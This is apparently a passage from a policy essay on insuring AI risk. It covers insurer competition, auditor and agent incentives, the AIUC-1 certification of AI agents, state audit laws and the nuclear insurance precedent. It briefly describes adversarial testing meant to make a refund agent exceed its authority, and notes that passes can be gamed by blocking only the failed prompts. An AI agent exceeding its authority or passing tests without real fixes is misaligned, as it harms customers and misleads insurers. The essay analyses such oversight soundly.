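Cyber insurance provides a recent test. After the ransomware surge, insurers raised the average premium for a stand-alone American policy by nearly half in 2021 and tightened their conditions. By 2024 the rapid price increases had ended. Trout's paper cites a report from that year by the rating agency AM Best titled *Hot Pricing Cools Off, Rapid Growth Stalls*. In 2026 Risk & Insurance reported that price cuts were slowing premium growth and that loss ratios were rising, and Sellers found prices still falling in October.

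Some of the safety conditions from the hard market have lasted. In January 2026, well into the soft market, cyber insurers still broadly agreed on requiring multi-factor authentication and attack-detection software, according to Trout. If competition always removed safety conditions, these should have been among the first dropped.

Requiring multi-factor authentication is a weak test of an insurer's discipline, because most companies that buy cyber insurance already have some form of it and few would leave over the requirement. A condition that customers resist, such as a technical inspection, would be a better test. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers competing in a fast-growing line to skip expensive technical assessments. CSIS argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify what customers claim. Trout's evidence that insurers now scan customers'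 systems continuously counts against CSIS's view of verification, although an outside scan cannot show whether every employee's account requires a second login step.

Loss ratios can help show whether cheaper cover reflects safer customers. Suppose insurers collect $100 in premiums and pay $45 in claims, a loss ratio of 45 percent, and then cut prices by 15 percent for the same cover.

| What happens to claims | Premium | Claims | Loss ratio |
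|---|---|---|---|
| They fall as much as prices | $85 | $38 | 45% |
| They stay the same | $85 | $45 | 53% |
| They rise by a tenth | $85 | $50 | 58% |

When the loss ratio rises while prices fall, as in 2026, claims have not dropped as fast as premiums. The required controls may still be preventing many attacks, since attackers have also grown more active. But safer customers can't justify all of the price cuts. Most likely, insurers kept requiring the basic controls but charged less for the remaining risk. It is harder to tell how strictly insurers check the controls, because price indexes don't record this.

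### Kidnap insurance at Lloyd's

In the unusual market for kidnap insurance, insurers have kept their discipline by watching one another. Kidnap insurance repays the ransom when criminals seize a policyholder's employee or relative. An insurer that pays a large ransom quickly can please its own customer at its competitors' expense, because kidnappers learn to demand more from everyone else.

The economist Anja Shortland described in 2017 how the few insurers at Lloyd's of London that sell kidnap insurance keep ransoms down. They use specialist negotiators, who bargain slowly. Customers must keep their policies secret, and the insurer repays a ransom afterwards instead of supplying the cash. An insurer that let ransoms rise would soon have to answer to its competitors, who work in the same market and use the same few negotiating firms.

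Trout reports that scholars consider this concentration critical to the insurers' success, but he also mentions anecdotal evidence that banning kidnap insurance reduced kidnappings in some places. The arrangement would be at risk if an insurer could sell kidnap cover without joining it.

Insurers covering AI need to be able to see when a competitor waives a condition. If a customer refuses a safety test and buys cover elsewhere, the new insurer takes on a dangerous risk and every other customer learns that the test is optional. If insurers had to report each refusal to a shared register, the next insurer would at least know about it. A single insurer or an industry mutual would remove much of the problem, but would leave customers with no alternative.

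### The case for competition

Competition also hurts insurers that assess risk badly. The Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* describes the pressure for accurate pricing as relentless. Suppose one insurer charges every company $200,000, while a rival can tell safer companies from riskier ones. The rival offers to cover the safer companies for $120,000 each and wins their business. The first insurer keeps only the riskier companies, loses money and has to improve its assessment or leave the market.

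Competition improves pricing most when insurers discover their mistakes quickly. A car insurer that misjudges young drivers finds out within a year or two. In American liability insurance, claims on product liability and similar policies took an average of five years or more to pay. At the end of 1989, nearly 12 percent of what insurers expected to owe for accidents in 1980 was still unpaid. A manager could underprice for most of a decade before the results became clear. Competition should therefore improve the pricing of cover for faulty refunds, which produce claims within weeks, much more than cover for disasters that might happen once in a century.

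Solvency rules can stop weak insurers from setting the price for everyone. After the failures of the 1980s, American states began requiring insurers with riskier business to hold more capital. These rules matter more where governments also protect customers. Harrington argued in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston that guarantees make customers less careful about choosing a safe insurer, so regulators have to impose the discipline that customers no longer do. A compulsory AI scheme with a guarantee fund would therefore need strict capital rules.

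Ratings provide another check, because many buyers will only deal with an insurer that a rating agency considers strong. Trout would require a rating of A or better from AM Best for compulsory AI cover, which would keep out the insurers with the least to lose. But a rating agency that doesn't understand a new risk can't tell whether an insurer is charging enough for it. The bond insurers had the highest ratings available until shortly before their losses became obvious, and the same agencies had given top ratings to many of the mortgage securities those insurers guaranteed.

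Experience should also help, because insurers learn which precautions work and how far to correct for the winner's curse, and reckless competitors eventually fail. But experience does not fix weak incentives to stay solvent. Harrington and Danzon linked such incentives to the signs of underpricing they found in general liability insurance, which was already an old and familiar line in 1980.

### Measuring whether a market is loosening

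Each sign of a loosening market can have an innocent explanation, so a regulator needs to collect the figure that would separate the two.

| Warning sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Prices fall without fewer losses | Premium and claims per $1 million of cover, for similar companies | Higher interest rates, or lower expenses |
| Insurers waive conditions | Share of policies issued after a failed or missing test | The insurer replaced the condition with a better one |
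| Limits rise | Total limits compared with the insurer's capital | The insurer bought sound reinsurance |
| Customers buy back exclusions cheaply | Price of removing the exclusion compared with the expected loss it adds | New evidence that the excluded loss is rare |
| Insurers raise old claims estimates | Change in each year's estimate after one, two and five years | A court ruling that raised costs for everyone |

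Prices need the most care because average premiums can mislead. If small shops start buying AI insurance, the average premium falls even though no insurer has cut a price. The regulator can avoid this by asking every insurer to quote each year for the same few invented companies, with the same safeguards and coverage limit. If the quote for one of them drops by 20 percent, the insurer should be able to show that claims or another cost fell by a similar amount.

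A cheap buyback is easier to check with arithmetic. Suppose the refund agent's policy has a $10 million limit but caps coverage at $1 million for payments the agent makes without approval. If there is a 2 percent chance of a $10 million claim from such payments, removing the cap adds $180,000 to the insurer's expected loss (2 percent of the extra $9 million). An insurer that removes the cap for $5,000 is charging less than 3 percent of that added loss.

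Revisions to an insurer's past claims estimates are the strongest evidence, but they appear last. If an insurer expects $20 million of claims from 2026 and raises that estimate to $26 million by 2028, the increase is 30 percent, about the average for 1981 in Harrington and Danzon's study. A regulator should compare the increase with those of competitors, because a change in the law would raise every insurer's estimates. If the insurer's estimates rise more than its competitors' and it also grows faster and relies more on reinsurance, it fits the pattern that Harrington and Danzon linked to deliberate underpricing.

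The earliest signs that competition is lowering standards appear in the safety conditions insurers set for coverage. Insurers usually know why they lost a quote, so the regulator can ask them which customers left because of a safety condition and which insurer each one went to. If several customers who failed the same test ended up with one insurer, the regulator should examine that insurer's files next. If an insurer has never lost a customer over a condition, either its competitors require the same things or it relaxes its conditions when customers object.

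## Checking that auditors and underwriting agents are paid to be strict

An insurer that resists pressure from its competitors can still have weak standards if it leaves the checking to firms that earn more when they approve a customer. Suppose the company with the refund agent buys a specialist policy. One firm wrote the safety standard, another audited the company against it, and a third priced and sold the policy. An insurer promised to pay claims and probably passed part of the risk to reinsurers. For each job, a reviewer should find out who does it, who pays them, and how much they would lose if the refund agent caused a $10 million claim.

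### Underwriting with another company's money

A managing general agent is a firm that chooses customers, sets prices and issues policies on behalf of an insurer, which supplies the capital and pays the claims. Insurers use these agents to enter specialist markets where they have few experts of their own. The agent usually earns a percentage of each premium as commission.

Suppose an agent earns 15 percent of each premium and has sold 100 policies like the one in the refund example, each with a $270,000 premium and a 2 percent chance of a $10 million claim. The next applicant fails a test, and the agent estimates that this applicant has a 4 percent chance of a claim. If the agent still sells the policy at the usual price, the insurer would expect to pay $400,000 in claims but keep only $229,500 of the premium. Whether the agent gains or loses from the sale depends on its contract.

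| How the insurer pays the agent | Agent's expected gain from selling the policy |
|---|---|
| 15% commission | $40,500 |
| Commission, plus 20% of any profit on the year's policies | About $32,000 |
| Commission, plus 20% of each policy's profit or loss | $6,400 |
| Commission, plus 30% of each policy's profit or loss | –$10,650 |

Profit-sharing is a weak remedy here. It costs the agent only about $8,000, because the agent's share of the profit can't fall below zero. Three claims in a year wipe out the profit on all the policies, and any further claims cost the agent nothing. An agent that shares losses as well as profits has a reason to refuse the applicant once its share exceeds about 24 percent. But it must also be able to pay, and 30 percent of a $10 million claim is $3 million, which a young company may not have.

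The agent also wants to keep its contract, which the insurer can end after bad results. But where claims are rare, bad results may take years to appear. Transit Casualty, an American insurer that failed in 1985, had let agents write policies in its name with little supervision. *Failed Promises* (1990), a report by a congressional subcommittee under John Dingell, described similar delegation at other failed insurers. The NAIC's model law on these agents requires insurers to review their work on site at least twice a year. Under the same model law, an agent that shares in the profits and also controls the claims estimates must wait five years for its share on liability policies.

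### How AIUC certifies an AI agent

AIUC, the startup whose founders proposed combining standards, audits and insurance, does several of these jobs itself. Certification to its standard usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the audit firm that became the standard's first authorised assessor. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, describes the insurance that follows.

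| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the AIUC-1 standard | AIUC, with advice from outside security executives |
| Finding gaps in the applicant's safeguards | AIUC |
| Helping the applicant fix them | AIUC |
| Running the technical tests | AIUC |
| Auditing the applicant against the standard | Schellman, or another accredited firm |
| Arranging the policy | AIUC |
| Paying claims | A partner insurer |

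AIUC-1 has mandatory and optional requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. One reliability requirement is that outside testers check at least every three months whether the agent invents answers. AIUC revises the standard on the first day of each quarter. A certificate lasts a year, during which the agent undergoes technical tests at least quarterly.

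AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, also uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The controls it lists restrict which tools the agent can use, cap its transactions and record what it does. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control that a company may select. An insurer would therefore have to read the audit report, not just the certificate, to learn whether the company had a person checking large refunds, which halved the risk in the earlier example.

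Schellman says its findings are free of conflicts of interest because it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. This separation helps, because the firm that signs the audit did not design the repairs. But AIUC helps fix the applicant's weaknesses and then runs the tests that show whether the repairs worked. If the auditor relies on those results, AIUC's testing is the weak point, even if the auditor is independent. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, which gives them some evidence of their own.

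AIUC might also be strict because it wants the insurance to be profitable. The strength of that incentive depends on AIUC's contract with the partner insurer, which a regulator should ask to see. If AIUC earns a plain commission, it is in the same position as the agent in the table's first row.

### What a certificate is evidence of

The steps, test schedule and requirements are documented, mostly by firms that sell the service, but this doesn't show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. In an interview with Goldman at AIUC's launch, its chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that agents that passed the audit could get better insurance terms, and that Toyota doesn't run its own crash tests. Better terms would show that AIUC's partner insurer trusts the audit, but not that certification prevents accidents.

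Endorsements don't show that either. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced in a press release that it had been certified and said the process involves thousands of adversarial scenarios. In the release, Schellman's chief executive called the testing of Fieldguide's platform among the most rigorous her firm had seen. The number of scenarios measures effort, and companies that fail certification have no reason to announce it.

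A proper test would compare the claims of certified and uncertified AI agents doing similar work. If 1 percent of certified agents and 2 percent of uncertified ones caused a claim each year, a researcher would need about 2,300 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in one year. Careful companies may be keener to get certified, so their agents might cause fewer claims even if certification had no effect. Someone other than AIUC or its auditors should do the comparison and adjust for this.

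According to Why You Should Join, AIUC retests the cases an agent failed until it passes them, so a pass may not show how the agent would handle new cases. Suppose an agent gives a harmful response to 3 percent of hostile prompts. A test with 1,000 prompts finds about 30 failures, and the company blocks only those 30 prompts. The agent then passes a retest on the same 30, but it might still fail nearly 30 of 1,000 new prompts. If the company had fixed the underlying weakness, failures on new prompts would drop sharply. An insurer should therefore ask whether the final test used prompts the company had never seen.

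### Rating agencies before 2008

An assessor can become lenient towards a paying customer without being corrupt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that assessed those securities. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could hire another.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those given the top rating in 2006, 83 percent were later downgraded. The ratings were badly wrong, but fees may not have been the reason, since many investors and economists who earned no rating fees also misjudged house prices.

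*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (John Griffin and Dragon Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pieces of other debts. A leading rating agency had often given its top rating to a larger part of a security than its own main model supported. The securities with the biggest upward adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. The problem was therefore both the model and the staff's departures from it, which went in the direction the agency's customers preferred.

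The best evidence on whether who pays affects strictness comes from corporate bond ratings in the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. The bond market changed in other ways during those years, but comparing two agencies' ratings of the same bonds rules out many of those changes as explanations.

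### The reinsurance spiral at Lloyd's

The rating agencies assessed risks that other people held. In the Lloyd's of London market in the 1980s, insurers themselves stopped assessing risks carefully because they expected to pass them on.

Lloyd's consisted of syndicates, groups of individual investors who let a professional underwriter commit their money. A syndicate that insured an oil platform would buy reinsurance from a second syndicate for losses above a certain amount. The second bought its own reinsurance from a third, which might buy from the first. Part of a large loss could therefore return to a syndicate that thought it had passed that loss on.

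Brokers earned a commission each time the risk changed hands, often around 10 percent of the premium. If one risk passed through seven contracts at that rate, a $1 million premium shrank to about $478,000 while the possible loss stayed the same, so someone in the chain must have been charging too little. But each underwriter could report a profit as long as no disaster happened, and the firms that managed the syndicates took fees and a share of those profits.

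In July 1988 an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The insured loss was about $1.4 billion, but Lloyd's syndicates claimed on one another until the total reportedly reached around ten times that. The loss ended up with the syndicates whose reinsurance ran out first, and many of their underwriters had not worked out how much they could owe. In 1994 an English court found that underwriters at the Gooda Walker agency had been negligent, in a case brought by about 3,000 investors. Lloyd's as a whole lost roughly £8 billion on business from 1988 to 1992, partly from large asbestos and pollution claims.

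An AI policy can have a similar chain on a smaller scale. Suppose a managing general agent sells a developer a $50 million policy with a 1 percent yearly chance of a full loss. The insurer named on the policy keeps 10 percent of the risk and reinsurers take the rest. A safeguard that halves the chance of loss saves $250,000 a year in expected claims, but the insurer gets only $25,000 of that. The other $225,000 goes to the reinsurers, who may never have seen the audit. A reinsurer that wants to know how much risk it holds should ask for the audit report and the right to send its own testers.

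### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories in polluting industries had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

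The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of honest work. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

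Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked in both groups, so differences in honesty between firms don't fully explain the result. Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

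This trial is much stronger evidence than the history of rating agencies because it assigned factories to each system at random. Its main limitation is that the researchers changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. The trial's auditors could also use instruments to measure pollution against a limit, whereas two competent testers could reach different conclusions about an AI agent whose answers vary from one run to the next. That would make it harder to prove that an auditor lied.

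The design is still easy to copy. An insurer or regulator could collect audit fees from developers in advance, assign auditors at random and have a separate team repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose an auditor gains $40,000 in future fees by passing a weak applicant. If the second team repeats one audit in ten and always catches a false pass, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $400,000 to make honesty more profitable. If it repeats half the audits, a penalty above $80,000 is enough.

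### What the 2026 state laws require

Three laws signed in 2026 deal with outside assessors of AI. None of them copies the main features of the Gujarat trial.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Nobody | Nobody, but it governs audits of compliance with other state laws | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before |
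| Payment | The company may pay, but not according to the result | Reasonable fee allowed | The developer hires the auditor |
| Independence | The company must not control the assessor | No conflicting interests, and no auditing one's own work | No financial interest in the developer |
| Penalty | The assessor can lose its designation | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
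| Main date | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Registration required from January 1, 2029 | Annual audits from January 1, 2028 |

SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Under an earlier draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model was certified. Removing that presumption was an improvement, because the insurer of a certified model still faces the claims and so has a reason to check the verifier's work.

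AB 1405 has more detailed rules for auditors. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they can't evaluate a system or control that they materially designed for the client. If AIUC's kind of help and testing were part of an audit required by state law, this rule could force AIUC to choose between helping a client and testing it. Auditors must also keep records for ten years and report the limits of what they examined. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the insurer.

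The rules on changing jobs are weaker than in the draft. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

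Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with annual revenue just over the law's $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue. The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report within 30 days, according to an overview of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

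The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects a framework must address, including catastrophic risks and the developer's internal use of its models. But a developer could pass by testing its sandbox once a year, as it promised, even if its agents change every month. An insurer would need to judge both whether the promise was good enough and whether the developer kept it.

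### Would licensed verifiers be stricter?

CSIS argues that governments should license the assessors and give their findings legal weight. Connecticut has enacted a pilot to license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Participation is voluntary for companies, and verification of a system will carry defined weight as evidence in civil lawsuits. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier every six months and give the verifier unredacted material. It would also let a federal agency order extra audits after a serious incident.

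CSIS contrasts these designs with the Illinois law, which it says sets no standards for auditors' independence, but Carahsoft's summary reports a ban on financial interests. CSIS also says that New York requires third-party audits, whereas Latham & Watkins find no equivalent duty there. CSIS is right that licensing would help, because a state that licenses an assessor can also stop it from working. However, the nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for CSIS's research. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) also names Fathom as the source of that bill.

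Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near misses, objects that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, as banks chose and paid the rating agencies. CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas verifiers would need a licence and their staff could not own shares in their clients. American regulators gained powers over rating agencies in 2007, but most of the damage had already been done. CSIS's reply answers only part of the objection, because Gujarat's auditors had state certification and still misreported. The reforms that made them more honest changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

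CSIS adds that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at stake. Ohio's bill, still in committee in early August, could weaken that safeguard. It would presume that a verified company was not liable for harms in the category the verifier had checked, unless there was clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as concealing a risk.

Suppose a company has a 2 percent yearly chance of causing $10 million of harm, and victims win 80 percent of their claims. The insurer expects to pay $160,000 a year, so a $60,000 safeguard that halves the risk saves it $80,000. If the presumption cuts victims' success rate to 10 percent, the insurer expects to pay $20,000, and the same safeguard saves it only $10,000. Because that is less than the safeguard costs, the insurer would have no financial reason to ask for it once the verifier had approved the company. This is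 less likely under Connecticut's approach if the courts treat verification as one piece of evidence among several.

### Questions to ask before trusting an audit

The most useful check is to work out how many dollars each party would lose if the audit were wrong. After a $10 million claim, an agent on plain commission loses nothing directly. An insurer that kept 10 percent of the risk loses $1 million, and its reinsurers lose $9 million. The auditor loses whatever it must pay under its contract or by order of a regulator or court, which may be nothing. Whoever bears most of the loss should receive the full audit report and have a say in choosing the auditor.

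A regulator should also find out who can dismiss the auditor. If the developer can, the regulator needs a list of every auditor the developer has hired or considered in the past five years, and the reasons for each change. A developer may have a good reason to switch, such as needing different expertise, but a switch is more suspicious if the old auditor had just reported a serious weakness and the new one didn't mention it. Assigning auditors at random, or requiring the insurer's consent to a dismissal, would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

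The regulator also needs to know what share of applicants failed at the first attempt and what share withdrew, because nearly everyone may pass eventually if auditors let applicants fix problems and try again. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to publish an example of an AI deployment that a financial institution restricted, delayed or rejected because the evidence was too weak. Certifiers could publish similar examples from their own applicants.

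Even a detailed failure rate can't show whether the auditor was right. If an auditor fails 5 of 100 applicants, it may be lenient or the applicants may have prepared well. The regulator can find out by having another team test 20 of the 95 that passed, using new prompts and without telling the auditor in advance which 20. If 8 of the 20 don't meet the standard, around 40 percent of the auditor's certificates are probably wrong, and the insurer should stop giving discounts for that auditor's certificates.

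## Choosing who insures catastrophic AI losses, and who stands behind them

Trout expects commercial insurers to sell a leading AI developer little more than $500 million of catastrophe cover. A regulator that wants developers to carry more cover has to find someone else to take the risk. The choice of who takes it also determines who inspects the developers and how much the inspectors' employer loses if inspections are lenient.

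| Who carries the risk | Reason to be strict | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Competing commercial insurers | They pay claims up to the limit | Customers leave for a laxer rival |
| A captive owned by one developer | Very little, because the parent pays either way | It accepts its parent's view of the risk |
| A mutual owned by several developers | Members pay for one another's disasters | Members go easy on one another, or keep newcomers out |
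| A compulsory pool of insurers | The insurers share every loss, and customers can't go elsewhere | Prices are high, and each insurer has only a small share at stake |
| Investors in catastrophe bonds | They lose their money in a disaster | They rely on a safety score they can't check |
| The government | Taxpayers pay | Cheap cover makes dangerous activity cheaper |

American nuclear power has used a pool, a mutual and a government guarantee, so its history is the best evidence on how they work.

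### How the Price-Anderson Act insured nuclear power

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't buy affordable insurance against a major accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Trout, the law made operators carry insurance, settled in advance who would pay after an accident, and promised government money above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. At first, the pool covered $60 million per accident, the government covered up to $500 million more, and victims could not claim anything beyond that total.

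In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a commitment from the reactor operators. If an accident at any reactor costs more than its own policy pays, every operator contributes to the excess through a "retrospective premium". *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report that AIUC led with co-authors from insurers, AI developers and research centres including GovAI, puts the insurers' layer of cover at about $500 million and the operators' layer at about $13 billion. The operators' layer comes to around $137 million for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors, so a utility can lose a great deal of money because of another operator's mistake.

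According to the AIUC report, the government pays for anything above those two layers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the Act as capping liability at the most insurance the industry can get, which is closer to the current law for large reactors. Congress has promised to consider further compensation after a disaster but has not committed to any sum. European countries layer their cover similarly. Tran gives the minimum layers under the Paris Convention, a nuclear liability treaty, as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

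American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on the liability cover that nuclear plant operators must buy, so a plant can't escape the surcharge for a poor rating by changing insurers. The insurers in the pool have gradually passed less of the risk to reinsurers, which Trout takes as a sign of growing confidence. But the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

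### Three Mile Island and the industry's response

The pool had insured reactors for more than twenty years when, on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in one of them, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped. The insurers paid evacuees' living expenses within days, and claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million.

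The insurance compensated people quickly, but it had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same early mistake and then corrected it. Nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island about this, though an organisation that insured and inspected plants across the country was well placed to do so.

The accident at Three Mile Island hurt the plant's owner more than its neighbours. The clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the owner's property insurance paid $300 million. The industry then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect plants and spread good practice. In 1980 it founded Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures its members' plants and helps pay for replacement electricity when a plant has to close. Some utilities had already formed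 a smaller mutual in 1973 as an alternative to the insurers' pools.

Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility that defied INPO would therefore put its insurance at risk. Trout also cites a case in which INPO helped to remove a utility's two top executives by sending its unheeded warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. The utility ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years. INPO had real influence, but it took this decisive step only after the regulator had shut the plant in March 1987, on learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

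### How good were the nuclear insurers' prices?

The strongest claim for nuclear insurers is that they estimated the risk better than the government did. The 1981 study of their premiums implied that a single reactor would have a serious accident, meaning damage to its core, about once in 400 years of operation. The government's Rasmussen report of 1975 estimated once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident about every four years and one every 200 years. Trout reports that a 1992 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, looked at actual events and found the insurers' figure more accurate.

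The timing of the 1981 study makes the insurers' accuracy less impressive. American power reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so dividing one accident by that total gives almost the same answer as the study. Trout dates the insurers' accuracy to the 1970s, but if the study used premiums set after the accident, the insurers were reacting to it rather than foreseeing it.

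The inferred rate also depends on how much of the premium the researchers assumed was for claims. Suppose a policy with a $300 million limit costs $1.5 million a year. If half of the premium pays for expected claims, it implies a full loss once in 400 years. If only a tenth does, and the rest pays for expenses and capital, it implies a full loss once in 2,000 years.

American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another accident that damaged a core. At a constant rate of one per 400 reactor-years, the insurers' estimate, there would have been about ten. Either reactors became much safer after 1979 or the estimate was too high, or probably both. The insurers were right to distrust the government's figure, and a regulator can learn from that. But the episode doesn't show that insurers can accurately price a disaster they have never seen.

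### What insurers added to a public regulator

In his January 2026 piece, Trout writes that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and he credits insurers with a good share of the decline. INPO and NEIL may well deserve some credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after 1979. Every American plant had both the insurers and the regulator, so comparing plants can't separate their effects.

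The pool's site ratings agree with the regulator's reports, which suggests that the pool's engineers can tell good plants from bad ones, but they may also be relying on what the regulator has already found. The insurers could not close a plant, as the regulator could. Their clearest addition was to charge a utility more after a poor inspection, which its finance department would notice even if the plant had broken no rule.

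The AI industry also differs from nuclear power in ways that weaken the precedent. In the 1980s most utilities were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so sharing a safety lesson lost them no customers. AI developers compete directly, and sharing the details of a failed test could show rivals how a developer's next model works. A meltdown also destroys the owner's plant, the main loss that NEIL insures, whereas an AI developer could harm thousands of strangers and still have a working model. A mutual that covered such harm would be insuring liability, so it could save money by helping its members win in court as well as by preventing harm.

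### Does a cap on liability subsidise the industry?

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that the cap on liability is a hidden subsidy, because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they might cause. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at up to $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

The AIUC report notes that the system has brought the government a modest net income. That is weak evidence, since anyone who insures a rare disaster makes money until it happens. The original fee was $30 a year for each megawatt of heat a reactor could produce, so $500 million of government cover for a typical large reactor of 3,000 megawatts would have cost $90,000 a year. At that price, the government would avoid losing money only if each such reactor caused a full loss no more than once in about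 5,500 years.

Trout argued in 2024 for capping AI developers' liability too. He reasoned that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap set well above that amount, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake. He also thought that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers only a little more careful.

The first argument works for a small developer. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. It can lose only its assets, so it expects to lose $1 million a year. If the law caps its liability at $2 billion and makes it insure that amount, its insurer expects to lose $2 million a year. The insurer then has twice as much reason to prevent the accident as the company had without insurance.

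The same cap has the opposite effect on a company with $100 billion in assets. The company would expect to pay $50 million a year without the cap, but with it the company and its insurer together expect to pay only $2 million, which reduces the incentive by 96 percent. A government can avoid this by requiring $2 billion of insurance and leaving the developer liable for everything above that. Trout's argument depends on a cap that exceeds what the developer could pay, which for the richest technology companies would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

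### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophic risks |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers can't exclude the named risks |
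| Which insurers qualify | Any, including captives | Only highly rated insurers, and no captives owned by a single developer |

He predicts that the broad mandate would achieve little. Several specialist insurers would compete for the business and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives.

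A captive saves on overheads, can write cover that nobody else sells, and can buy reinsurance directly. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Microsoft both have one. But a captive adds almost no outside scrutiny, because the developer it insures controls it. Suppose a developer puts $200 million into a captive that promises to pay claims of up to $2 billion. If the developer's managers underestimate the risk, the captive will too. It also has less reason to fear a poor credit rating, because it needs no other customers. A reinsurer might insist on inspecting the developer before taking the other $1.8 billion, but that scrutiny would come from the reinsurer, not the captive.

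Part of this prediction is already visible without a mandate. Insurers are adding AI exclusions, specialist policies cover at most about $50 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. Evidence from car insurance also gives the prediction some support. In a 2004 study of American states, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers but increased traffic deaths, which is consistent with moral hazard.

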